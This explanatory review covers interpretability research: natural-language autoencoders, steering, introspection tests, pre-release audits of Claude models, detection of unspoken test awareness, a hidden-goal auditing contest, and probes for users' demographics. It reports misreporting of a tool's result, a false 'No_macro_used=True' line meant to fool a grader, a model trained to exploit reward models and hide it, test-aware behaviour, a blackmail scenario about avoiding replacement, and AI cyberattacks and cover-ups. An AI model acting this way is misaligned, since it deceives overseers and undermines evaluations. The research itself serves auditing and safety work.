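Because an NLA can turn text back into an activation, a researcher can edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this with the couplet that Lindsey and colleagues had used to study planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, now on Opus 4.6. At the end of the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the description already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese", and passed both versions through the reconstructor. The difference between the two results, Δ, gave a direction for steering:

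h → h + α ‖h‖ × Δ / ‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength. They added it at that one token.

When the intervention was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared from the second line, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". This worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. Replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect in Opus 4.6, but it worked in Haiku with an NLA trained at the layer where the earlier study had located the plan.

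The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the steering might simply have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with a system prompt showing that even numbers earned a reward, and it almost always gave an even number. They then changed only "reward" to "penalty" in the description. Steering with the difference made odd answers much more frequent than steering in a random direction did. This is better evidence that the description captured something the model was using. However, the behaviour itself was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

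### False claims in the descriptions

One description from the rabbit experiment quotes the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives as an example of a hallucination, since nothing like it appears in the prompt. Such confabulations are common. To study them, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary texts. Claude Haiku 4.5 then extracted every claim about the text that it could check and judged whether the claim was true and how specific it was. They found several patterns:

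- Claims about a text's theme were true more often than claims about names, quotations or other details. Given a text on Korean historical records, the NLA might correctly identify the subject but name a source that the text never mentions. Most false claims were at least related to the text.
- Claims that recurred were more reliable. The researchers described each of the last ten tokens of a text separately, and true claims about the final token had also appeared at earlier tokens more often than false ones had.
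- Training did not help. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat while the FVE rose.

The researchers read descriptions for themes, look for repetition, and check important findings with another method. These are sensible habits, but repeated descriptions are not independent evidence. Neighbouring activations contain much of the same information, and the same verbalizer describes them all, so it may well repeat a mistake.

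All these results concern claims about the text, which anyone can check against the text. The more interesting claims are about what the model is planning or suspects. There is nothing to check those against, so nobody knows whether they are false more or less often than claims about the text.

### What reconstruction can verify

The reconstructor sees only the description, so a high FVE shows that the description as a whole carries information about the activation, but it is much weaker evidence about any single sentence. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, deleting a true claim increased the error more, on average, than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to identify the false claims in a given description. Deleting a false claim related to the text also increased the error more than deleting an unrelated false claim, which may explain why training doesn't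 remove confabulations. The name of the wrong Korean king still points the reconstructor towards Korean history, and the loss rewards anything that brings the reconstruction closer to the activation.

Describing the prompt also raises the FVE. A verbalizer trained only to imitate summaries of the preceding text scored 0.3 to 0.4. This resembles the baseline that Garg measured for probes. For researchers studying what the model itself has inferred, the part of the score above this baseline matters most.

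The parts of an activation that explain most of its variance need not be the ones that matter for behaviour. In Gurnee and colleagues' experiments, 10–15% of a concept's variance was responsible for most of its effect on the answer. An NLA with an FVE of 0.8 leaves a fifth of the variance unexplained, and we can't tell from the score whether that fifth is noise or includes the model's main reason for its answer.

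Reconstruction also can't show whether the target model or the verbalizer made an inference. Suppose an activation encodes only that the user mentioned the school run, and the verbalizer writes that the user is a parent. The reconstructor is a language model that has learned to associate the school run with parents, so it may rebuild the activation accurately from either wording. The verbalizer could therefore draw conclusions that the target model never drew, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues regard as the most worrying limit of the method. A linear probe or a lens has much less capacity to make such inferences. Editing the description and steering the target model with the result is a better test, because it depends on how that model responds.

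### Asking the model itself

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons for using an NLA instead of asking the model what it was thinking, which would take less effort. First, a model that answers a follow-up question can reread the whole conversation and combine clues that it had not combined at the time, while the verbalizer has only a single activation to work with. Second, the model may answer dishonestly, and the verbalizer's training rewards complete descriptions. They offer the first reason as speculation, and the verbalizer's own confabulations weaken the second. NLAs have a clearer advantage over oracles, because a question such as whether the model thinks the user is Russian can prompt a plausible guess, and an NLA receives no such hint.

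Models have some access to their own activations. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked what it noticed. When they added the lens direction for "lightning" to the activations of the user's message, the model reported lightning and did not use the word elsewhere in its reply. Across 100 concepts, it named the right one in most trials. Adding the part of a concept's representation outside the lens directions produced few such reports, even at several times the strength. If that holds generally, a model can report on only a small part of what it computes.

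Models may also need very little introspective ability to pass such tests. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, gave OLMo 3 32B, an open model, nine numbered sentences, altered the activations of one and asked which it was. The finished base model was right 89.6% of the time, compared with 11.1% by chance. A linear probe reached 99.1%. The probe had already scored 98.3% early in the model's training, when the model was still guessing, and 37.2% before training began. So the alteration is easy to detect, and reporting it does not require a general ability to inspect one's own computation. When the researchers altered activations at the seventh layer instead of the first, the model's accuracy fell to 37.7%. Rubin and colleagues conclude that success at locating a change is weak evidence that a model can explain its reasoning.

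What a model writes without being asked can be incomplete too. In the experiment with odd and even numbers, the reward in the system prompt changed Opus 4.6's answer, yet the model never mentioned it. In another test, Sonnet 4.5 worked out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting, as instructed. The lens showed "nine" and then "seven", but the copied sentence gave no sign of the calculation. Gurnee and colleagues also wrote the start of some replies so that the model chose an option it had earlier rejected. The word "BUT" became prominent in the readout, and in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for that option. These artificial tests show that a model's text can leave out something it has computed or that has changed its answer, but not how often this happens in ordinary conversations.

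For many purposes, a model's text is still enough. Karvonen and colleagues could detect a model's false statements with an oracle, but simple prompting also did well. When Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle why a model was about to change course in its reasoning, its answers averaged 1.26 points out of 5 when it was given only the last activation and 2.10 when it was given the last 50. The second score was higher than Qwen3-8B's when it answered the same question from the full text, but still less than half the maximum.

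## Auditing a frontier model before release

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its researchers audited the model for unsafe behaviour and used interpretability methods to investigate what they found. In an audit, unlike a toy task, nobody knows the right explanation beforehand, or even whether there is anything to find. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe cases in which they used a natural-language autoencoder (NLA) to describe an activation in text, then checked the description by other means.

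### A tool that returned the wrong number

Automated tests had shown that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored a tool's output when the result was surprising. In one transcript, the user asked the model to solve a simple arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the conflict. According to its system prompt, users could not see tool outputs, but the model had to report results accurately.

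The model may have misreported the tool's result because it set out to deceive the user or because it relied on its own arithmetic. The NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and later returned to that answer. References to deception appeared only at the token where it misreported the result. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone.

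They then made an attribution graph. Features for "ends in 91" were active while the model was still reading the problem, and a feature for "ends in 92" was active on the tool's output. Both influenced the final answer, but the earlier features influenced it more. So two very different methods support the idea that the model used an answer it had already calculated. The graph did not test the conclusion about deception, which depends on the NLA alone. This case was also easier to analyze because it resembled a toy task, with a short sum and a single number to trace back from.

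The audit also covered early versions of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian or Arabic. In five such transcripts, the NLA descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language of the reply long before the model began writing in it. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and they later found such examples. These examples are better confirmation than a second reading of the activations, because they exist whether or not the NLA is reliable. Proving that they caused the problem would require retraining the model without them.

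A case from the later audit of Claude Mythos Preview is harder to check. The model had to complete a task without using macros, but it used one and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. The NLA's explanation described the model as reasoning about a grader and intending the line to mislead it, though the model's written output contained none of this reasoning. Readers can confirm from the script that the line was false, but they can't check the motive against the text.

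### Measuring unspoken awareness of a test

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better in it than it would with real users. Companies usually look for this by having a language model search the tested model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but a model can recognise a test without writing anything about it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute, which asked models after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation. The detection rate rose from 12.5% for Opus 4.5 to 45.5% for Opus 4.6, while the rate of spontaneous remarks about being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

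Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to measure the unspoken part in Opus 4.6 as follows:

1. Choose 50 random tokens from the model's responses in a transcript, leaving out tool calls.
2. Use the NLA to describe the activation at each token.
3. Have a grader mark each description that refers to a test or benchmark.
4. Count the transcript as aware if the grader marks at least one of the 50.

The grader had to distinguish awareness of a test from mere description of the material. It counted a reference to a "GPQA-style question" (GPQA is a benchmark of difficult science questions) as awareness, but not a guess that a chemistry problem came from an Indian school exam. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader 97% of the time.

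For comparison, they applied the method to 50 transcripts of real work in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. It flagged two (4%), both conversations about designing evaluations. In 10 of 16 alignment or capability evaluations, it flagged more than 5% of transcripts. In seven of those 10, the model never mentioned a test. The model said it might be in a test in more than 5% of transcripts only in a scenario where it can avoid being replaced by blackmailing an engineer.

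The comparison with real work is rough because two cases out of 50 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 14%. An evaluation that scored 6% or 7% would not clearly stand out, though higher scores are more convincing.

The scores also depend on how many tokens the researchers sample. If the grader marks a fraction q of a transcript's descriptions, and the samples are independent, the chance of flagging that transcript is

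1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

where n is the number of sampled tokens. With q at 1%, the chance is 10% for 10 tokens, 39% for 50 and 87% for 200, although the model is the same in each case. A score of 20% therefore doesn't mean that the model thought a test was 20% likely, or that it recognised 20% of the tests. The scores are useful only for comparing evaluations or conditions measured in the same way.

Even those comparisons can go wrong. In the blackmail scenario, the NLA measure was lower than the rate of stated awareness. The responses ran to thousands of tokens, so a random sample of 50 could easily miss a brief remark about a test. But the researchers could not explain why descriptions of tokens right next to such remarks did not mention a test.

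They checked whether the measure at least moves in the right direction by using two interventions that should change how likely the model is to suspect a test. The first was steering. Steering towards awareness of testing raised the measure on all six evaluations, and steering away lowered it. The second was having Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more natural. For example, a GPQA question about identifying a compound became a casual message from someone who had just made it in a laboratory. The measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were within the noise.

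These checks are weaker than they look. Steering adds the "testing" direction to the same activations that the NLA reads, so the NLA might detect the addition directly. Rewriting a prompt makes the text look less like a test to any reader, including the NLA's verbalizer. If the verbalizer reconstructs some of the text and judges for itself whether it is a test, its descriptions will mention tests less often after the rewrite, regardless of what the model recognised.

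### Testing the detectors on a model that marks its own awareness

To provide the missing labels, Donnelly and colleagues made a model organism, a model deliberately trained to have a property that researchers want to study. They first trained Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 invented documents about a family of models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training removed mentions of evaluation from the model's reasoning but kept the symbol in its answers.

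They then tested ten linear probes, 22 readouts from the Jacobian lens and a set of activation oracles. Each method used activations from before the symbol appeared to predict whether the model would write it. None did consistently better than chance. The probe that Nguyen and colleagues tested had done better, but their labels recorded where a prompt came from, which may differ from what the model recognised.

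This result has limits too. The researchers built all the detectors on the original Qwen model, so the extra training may have moved the information to directions the detectors did not cover. They did not test NLAs. The symbol also appeared mostly in answers to exam-style questions. Without a special system prompt, it appeared in 90.8% of answers on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, but in none on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. With a system prompt stating that the model belonged to the invented family and was being evaluated, it appeared in 94.3% of HarmBench answers. A detector of suspicion about safety tests might therefore be useful even if it failed to predict the symbol. Even so, Donnelly and colleagues had expected detection to be easier here than in a commercial model, because the cues were conspicuous.

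Anthropic has continued to measure evaluation awareness in its audits. In November 2026 it released Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2, which *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same underlying model with different safeguards. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from the automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readouts connect awareness of a test to something the model chose to do. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, Opus 5.5 in 36%, Mythos 5.1 in 35% and Opus 5 in 32%.

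These figures can't be compared with those for Opus 4.6, because a transcript now scores above 5 only if recognising the test affected the model's choices. The share of transcripts with any sign of awareness may therefore be higher than 43%. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no indication of how awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't tell how far to discount the good results in the rest of the audit.

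Anthropic estimated the effect of test awareness on an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had shown no misaligned behaviour in tests where previous models had shown some. When the researchers subtracted a direction for awareness of testing from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Google DeepMind's team, uses this as its main example of useful interpretability, but warns that such a change might be a side effect of the intervention.

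### A contest to find a hidden goal

Real audits don't show how often a method misses something, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested NLAs on a model whose hidden behavior was already known. Marks and colleagues had trained this model, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, to exploit reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents, supposedly about research at Oxford, which claimed that all reward models share 52 odd preferences, such as for chocolate in recipes and against advising people to see a doctor. They then trained it to act on 47 of the preferences and conceal that it was doing so.

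The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers chose because it did not know about the original experiment. It could talk to the target model, and in different runs it also had an NLA, an SAE, a search tool for the training data, or some combination. To succeed, it had to report that the target knew its odd habits exploited documented flaws in reward models; listing the habits was not enough. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports.

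| Training data the agent could search | Result without an NLA or SAE | Adding an NLA | Adding an SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No reliable success | Agent could find the cause | No reliable gain |
| Pretraining data only | Search worked well | No gain | No reliable gain |
| All training data | Worse than with pretraining data only | More wins | No reliable gain |

In a typical successful audit without training data, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed chocolate in the response and ran the NLA on that response. Some of the NLA's descriptions referred to known biases of reward models. The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias, so it helped identify the habit but not the reason for it. NLAs did not significantly increase the number of habits the agents found.

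Agents were less successful when they could search more of the training data. The invented documents were in the pretraining data, and agents limited to that data found them almost immediately by searching for "reward model". Agents with all the data tended to assume that the problem came from later training, so they searched the data from that stage first. An ordinary search may be enough when a company has the relevant data and the agent knows where to look.

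Neither the NLA nor the SAE had the invented documents in its own training data, but the NLA started as a copy of the target model, which had learned from them. A company auditing its own model could also start from a copy. However, a description mentioning the Oxford research may then have come partly from the verbalizer's memory rather than from the activation. The source hardly matters in this contest, since the target had the same memory, but it would matter a great deal in an audit meant to find out what a model was thinking at a particular moment.

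The contest also has several features of a toy task. The model had one implanted secret, the researchers knew what it was, and the agent's instructions said that the model was misaligned. The researchers also revised an earlier grading rubric to give more credit for evidence from inside the model. This change favours the kind of tool they were testing, although they had reasons for it and checked the new rubric against 22 reports they graded themselves.

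The choice of layer is a more serious problem, because an auditor who doesn't know the secret can't know which layer would reveal it. The NLA read activations from just before the middle of the network, where an earlier study had found a feature for reward-model bias. Explanations from NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through often mentioned individual preferences but never the bias behind them. The NLA that the researchers evaluated for Opus 4.6 also reads a layer two-thirds of the way through.

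### Why two leading teams changed course

For years, the field's most ambitious aim was to reverse-engineer a network completely, by breaking it into understandable parts and describing how they produce its behaviour. Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that it had moved away from this goal over the previous year. It now starts from a problem that matters for the safety of future models and chooses a "proxy task", a test on current models, to measure progress. Examples include extracting a hidden goal and suppressing a model's awareness that it is being tested.

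*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives two main reasons for the change. First, models had become more interesting to study, with behaviours such as gaming their training rewards and recognising when they were being tested. Second, the results of full reverse-engineering had been disappointing, including the team's own. SAEs still left large errors that showed no sign of disappearing. Networks compensated for damage, as with the backup heads in GPT-2, which made interventions hard to interpret. Models also increasingly worked through long sessions with tools, where a single behaviour depends on many separately sampled tokens.

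The team also regretted judging its 2024 work on SAEs by how accurately it could reconstruct activations with fewer features, without knowing what level of error would be good enough for any purpose. The Sonnet 4.5 audit seemed to confirm the point, since the best tool for suppressing awareness of testing was a direction calculated from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the post, has gone further. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for the organisation 80,000 Hours, Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead".

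A year later, Anthropic's team announced a similar change, mainly towards work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey explains that companies can no longer rely as much on reading what their models write. Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Claude and other AI systems had also carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems, and had tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators wanted to know what the model was "thinking" at the time, but its output did not always show this. Anthropic's team still does some basic research on how models think and generalise.

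### The case for full reverse-engineering

Neither team claims that full reverse-engineering is impossible. Google DeepMind's team calls it one bet among several, but wants its supporters to show results on practical tasks. Several critics think this standard is mistaken.

One reader of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that nobody can foresee how the most important discoveries will be used. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and might have abandoned them if they had needed results within ten years. Another reader replied that nearly all progress comes from small improvements, and that these could substantially reduce the risks from AI. The historical argument is hard to assess because we forget most of the open-ended research that failed.

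*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the more specific objection that researchers who have to beat simpler methods on a benchmark will keep whatever improves the score, whether or not it explains anything. It considers NLAs a failure because nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a description, and the description may be invented. The hidden-goal contest partly answers this objection, because an agent had to find the reason for the model's behaviour to win. But the NLA contributed only clues, and the agent still could not explain how the model carried out its goal.

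In a 2021 paper quoted by testingthewaters, Elhage and colleagues originally hoped that reverse-engineering might help people anticipate the safety problems of models not yet built, as well as explain known ones. A proxy task can only test for a problem that somebody has already thought of. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that their own method could miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, because the model may be unable to put the trigger into words even when mechanistic methods can detect it.

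Cammarata is more hopeful about the ambitious goal. He argues, as a working hypothesis, that most neurons have understandable roles. If so, researchers could have AI agents run large-scale experiments on the network directly, without first using an SAE to untangle it. This would remove superposition from Google DeepMind's list of obstacles and avoid the errors that SAEs introduce. But even if every neuron were readable, the network could still compensate when a researcher switched some of them off, and the behaviour of a model acting as an agent would still depend on thousands of sampled tokens and the results of its tools.

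## Probes for a user's age, gender, education and social class

In 2024 researchers at Harvard built a chatbot with a dashboard that displayed the model's apparent estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The estimates were read from Llama-2-Chat-13B with linear probes. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) took the probes' high accuracy as evidence that the model has an internal "user model". Later researchers reused their methods and data, and in October 2026 a re-analysis showed that the accuracy was much weaker evidence than it had seemed.

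### Role-played users and two kinds of probe

Chen and colleagues could not find real conversations with labelled users, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write both sides of each conversation. In a typical prompt, they specified that the user was male and added, "Make sure the conversation reflects this user's gender." They labelled each conversation with the group named in its prompt. The resulting dataset had 13,900 conversations, with 1,000 to 1,500 for each group.

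To check the labels, the researchers had GPT-4 classify each user from the conversation. Its classifications matched the labels 88% of the time for age, 93% for gender and 95% for socioeconomic status. They reported no figure for education because GPT-4 could not assign a level unless the user stated it. They also dropped a non-binary category after finding that the conversations and the probes conflated gender identity with sexual orientation.

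They then trained two sets of probes on activations from different tokens. For the reading probes, they added the unfinished sentence "I think the gender of this user is" (or the equivalent for another characteristic) as the start of the chatbot's reply, and used the activation at its last token. For the control probes, they used the activation at the last token of the user's final message, where the model is about to answer. The added sentence prompts a guess that the model might not otherwise make, so the setup for the control probes is closer to an ordinary conversation.

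Reading probes were 94% to 98% accurate, and control probes were 91% to 96% accurate. Asking the chatbot directly worked much less well. When the user asked about their own gender, it declined to guess in 88% of conversations. Even when the researchers wrote the start of its answer, it named the right level of education only 45% of the time.

### Steering and the dashboard

Chen and colleagues changed the model's apparent representation of the user by adding a control probe's direction to the activations in ten layers while the model wrote its answer. They wrote 30 questions for each characteristic, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They steered the model towards one group for one answer and a contrasting group for another, then asked GPT-4 which answer was aimed at, say, a woman. GPT-4 chose correctly for 93% of the gender questions, 97% of those on socioeconomic status,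 and all of those on age and education. Guessing would give 50%. With the reading probes' directions, GPT-4's accuracy was between 80% and 93%.

Steering changed some answers in ways a user would want to know about. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the model first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers steered it towards a user of low socioeconomic status, it claimed there were no direct flights.

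Nineteen people then used the dashboard while planning an outfit, a trip or an exercise routine. After six messages, its readings of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average, which surprised several of them. But all 19 had degrees, at least 17 were young adults, and 11 were women. A dashboard that always displayed "adult, college-educated, female" would have been right at least 82% of the time.

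The readings were also less accurate for women (58.6% over all messages) than for men (70.4%). The dashboard classified two women as men with little schooling, one after she asked for camping ideas and the other after she mentioned that she owned no dresses. The sample is too small to establish a general difference, but these errors follow familiar stereotypes.

Participants liked the dashboard, particularly the controls, which let them set a characteristic and get a new answer. Nearly half found biased responses this way. When one participant set socioeconomic status to low, the model shortened a ten-day Maldives itinerary to eight days. Three got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male.

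One man kept getting suggestions for dresses while the dashboard showed him as female. Such errors are arguably better evidence of a user model than correct readings, because here the reading matched the language model's behaviour rather than the man's actual gender. But these are anecdotes, and something in the conversation could have caused both the reading and the suggestions without the model inferring anything about the user.

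### What word counts can do

Garg tested a simple classifier on the same conversations without using a language model. The classifier's only inputs were the frequencies of words, word pairs and fragments of two to four characters.

| Characteristic | Reading probe | Control probe | Word and letter fragments | Fragments, trained on GPT-3.5 and tested on Llama-2-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
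| Gender | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Education | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.97 | no data |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.90 |

*Accuracy. Probe figures from Chen and colleagues, the others from Garg.*

All four reading probes are within the 95% confidence interval of this floor, and all four control probes are below its central estimate. Gender leaves the most room for a probe to do better. With a ceiling of 1, the share of the headroom that the reading probe recovers is

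U = (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92) = 0.25

or 0.27 before rounding. The floor's confidence interval runs from 0.89 to 0.94, so U could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 0.45. In Chen and colleagues' validation set of 480 conversations, the two points between probe and floor amount to about ten conversations.

The classifier did about as well when it saw only the user's messages, so the cues are in what the role-played users wrote. When Garg trained it on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's, accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90. Garg concludes that some of the cues come from the style of the model that wrote the conversations. For gender, style explains very little of the drop. A classifier trained and tested on Llama-2-Chat's conversations reached only 0.77, because they contained fewer cues to gender. Classifiers trained and tested the same way reached 0.93 for age and 0.97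 for socioeconomic status, so style may account for five to seven percentage points of the drop in those two cases.

The published accuracies therefore neither establish nor rule out that Llama-2-Chat has a user model. Some of the prompts suggested that users might reveal their gender by how they referred to their partner, and a probe could pick up the words "my husband" from the activations whether or not the model had inferred anything about the user. But a classifier based on word counts already reaches 0.92 to 0.98, so a probe could hardly score higher even if the model identified every user's attributes correctly.

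Chen and colleagues found that probe accuracy generally rose in later layers, and took this as a sign that the probes were not simply picking up the raw text. But later layers may just encode the same wording in a form a linear probe can use more easily.

Chen and colleagues also ran one test on real people. Without further training, the reading probe identified the gender of 3,044 Reddit users from five comments each with an accuracy of 0.85, averaged over men and women, compared with 0.70 for the control probe. The reading probe had evidently learned something that applies beyond role-played conversations. But they give no minimum word count for the comments, and men and women may well write about different subjects on Reddit. The reading probe's higher accuracy also depended on the added sentence, so it mostly shows that the model can guess a writer's gender when prompted to.

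### What the steering results add

Steering, which Barez and colleagues call a causality test for probes, provides a separate kind of evidence. Word counts in the training data can't explain why steering changed the answers, and steering along arbitrary directions is unlikely to have let GPT-4 pick the right group almost every time.

It is less clear what the directions represent. In the training conversations, role-played women and men presumably also differed in their topics and vocabulary. A direction that separates them may represent "this user is a woman", topics and words associated with women, or a mixture. Any of these could produce answers that GPT-4 would match to a female user, especially since it had to choose one of the two. The researchers also used only questions whose answers might depend on the characteristic. They did not test whether the effect was specific to the user.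 A belief about the user should change the outfit the model suggests for her but not the one it suggests for her brother.

A later experiment suggests that words are at least part of the effect. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) trained probes on plain introductions such as "Hello I am a 16-year-old", which avoid role-played stereotypes. Steering along these probes' directions made three open models more likely to take the stated group into account. As the steering got stronger, though, the answers broke down until they consisted only of the group's name. Steering towards "no information" generally failed to remove stereotypes from the models' advice and stories, and even made the models mention the stereotyped group more often.

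Many different directions can also have the same effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, show this with a simple argument. For small interventions, the change in the output is approximately

change ≈ α J v

where α is the strength, v is the direction and J contains the slopes of the output with respect to the activation. If J v₀ = 0 for some direction v₀, then v and v + v₀ change the output equally. Suppose an activation has two numbers and the later layers use only the first. Adding (1, 0) or (1, 5) then gives the same answer, but a probe that reads the second number would detect a large difference between them.

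In experiments on two open models, adding a random perpendicular vector to a steering direction changed traits such as formality by only about 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average. Two directions for positive sentiment gave similar results even though they pointed in partly opposite directions. This similarity could equally mean that neither direction had much effect, so the algebra is more convincing than this comparison.

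*Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) found that ready-made directions for roles the model can play reduced sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, about as well as a direction designed for that purpose. It compared each direction with ten random ones at the same strength, a control that would also have been useful in the dashboard study.

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the reading probes were more accurate but the control probes steered the model better, so neither accuracy nor steering identifies one direction as the model's belief about the user. The steering results do show that the model's answers are sensitive to something associated with each group, which matters for fairness whether or not that something is a belief about the user.

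### The data a decisive test would need

A better test needs conversations that contain information about the characteristic without giving it away in the wording. For example, a user who started school in the year the Berlin Wall fell is in their early forties, but working this out takes knowledge and arithmetic that a classifier trained on word counts lacks. Researchers would have to measure how accurate such a classifier is on each dataset and estimate how well a careful reader could do.

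The users should also be real people who have reported their own characteristics. Users played by a model are a poor substitute because the model supplies its own stereotypes. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports that models answering survey questions as a particular person tie attitudes to demographics more closely than real people do. Simulated users also carry traces of their training data. In *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026), a classifier trained on real conversations could tell which of two datasets a simulated user came from 59% to 75% of the time, against 50% by chance. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), people checked attributes that software had extracted from conversations, and they rejected or were unsure about a higher proportion for real users than for synthetic ones.

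The data should include many people who don't fit the stereotype, such as men who design clothes, so that a probe for gender and a probe for topic give different answers. It should also include conversations for which the right answer is "unknown", like the neutral questions in *DAIQ* (2025), where a model should decline to guess.

Neplenbroek and colleagues tested people who defy the stereotype, but their conversations were scripted. After the introduction, the user asked about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits that were either neutral or stereotypical of some group. When the items were stereotypically Asian and no race was stated, the probe on Gemma 2 9B classified the user as Asian 98.8% of the time, compared with 7.4% in neutral conversations. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 24.6% and zero. A classifier that had seen only the words of the introductions would have had little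 basis for connecting these items to the group, so the models must have linked them. The probe might still be detecting the concept "Asian", which a question about miso soup could evoke regardless of the user's race.

When the user stated one identity and then discussed topics associated with another, the probes' readings often matched the topics rather than the stated identity. For non-binary and white users, and for users with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests, the probe on Gemma classified them as the stereotyped group 56% to 74% of the time and as the stated group 24% to 39% of the time. Gemma's advice and stories also mentioned the wrong gender in an additional 8% to 26% of answers. This link between a wrong reading and changed behaviour is fairly good evidence that the probe detects something the model uses. However, the probes were not always reliable. In neutral conversations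 with no information about age, the probes on Llama and Gemma drifted towards "child".

*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing these probes on real users. It uses more than 34,000 English conversations between chatbots and some 2,700 people who had reported their own characteristics. The researchers trained probes on Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B, and kept each participant's conversations in the same data split so that a probe's accuracy could not come from identifying people in its training data.

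The probes generally did slightly better than guessing in some later layers. The best scores were around 40 out of 100 with all groups included and around 70 with two groups of equal size, on a measure that weights each group equally. The researchers also asked a larger model, Kimi K2.6, to identify users' groups. It did better than always naming the most common group for only two of seven characteristics, gender and English proficiency.

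Models may still represent their users' characteristics despite these low scores. A single conversation about recipes may contain no clue to the user's education, and nobody knows how well an ideal reader would do. A probe trained on people's true characteristics can also miss a model's consistently wrong inferences about users, which stereotypes would produce. However, the probes were compared only with random guessing and always choosing the most common group, not with a classifier based on word counts, so even their modest success could come from the users' wording.

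The same study followed conversations with a question about salary, benefits, health, law or politics and measured whether the advice differed between groups. Statistically significant gaps in recommended salary averaged about $360 between the most distinct groups, while individual conversations could shift the recommendation by up to $20,000. The topic of the conversation was generally the best predictor of the advice. Conversations about job hunting lowered the recommended salary, and younger people were more likely to have them. The model could therefore recommend slightly less to younger users without having inferred their age, so unequal treatment of groups does not prove that the model has a user model either.

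### Displaying and acting on the readings

A dashboard presents its reading as a fact about what the model has inferred about the user. If the reading is wrong, the user may be hurt by an inference the model never made, or may correct something that had no influence on the answer. Six of Chen and colleagues' participants said that seeing the user model could be uncomfortable, particularly when it was wrong. One said that a poor user might not enjoy having to set their own status to "low". A woman who got better answers after changing her gender to male on the dashboard said that it made her sad.

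Displays can also create unwarranted trust. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), an interface that used activations to predict a chatbot's personality significantly increased people's trust. That increase would be a drawback if the predictions were no more informative than word counts.

Users can find even accurate inferences unwelcome. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users inferences that a language model had drawn from their own chat histories. The participants rated 215 inferences and were mostly curious rather than upset, but 14 were uncomfortable with at least one. Of the inferences that caused discomfort, 22 were inaccurate and 15 were accurate but unwelcome, for instance about gender identity or unpublished research. One mistake arose because the system treated a job description the user had pasted in as information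 about the user.

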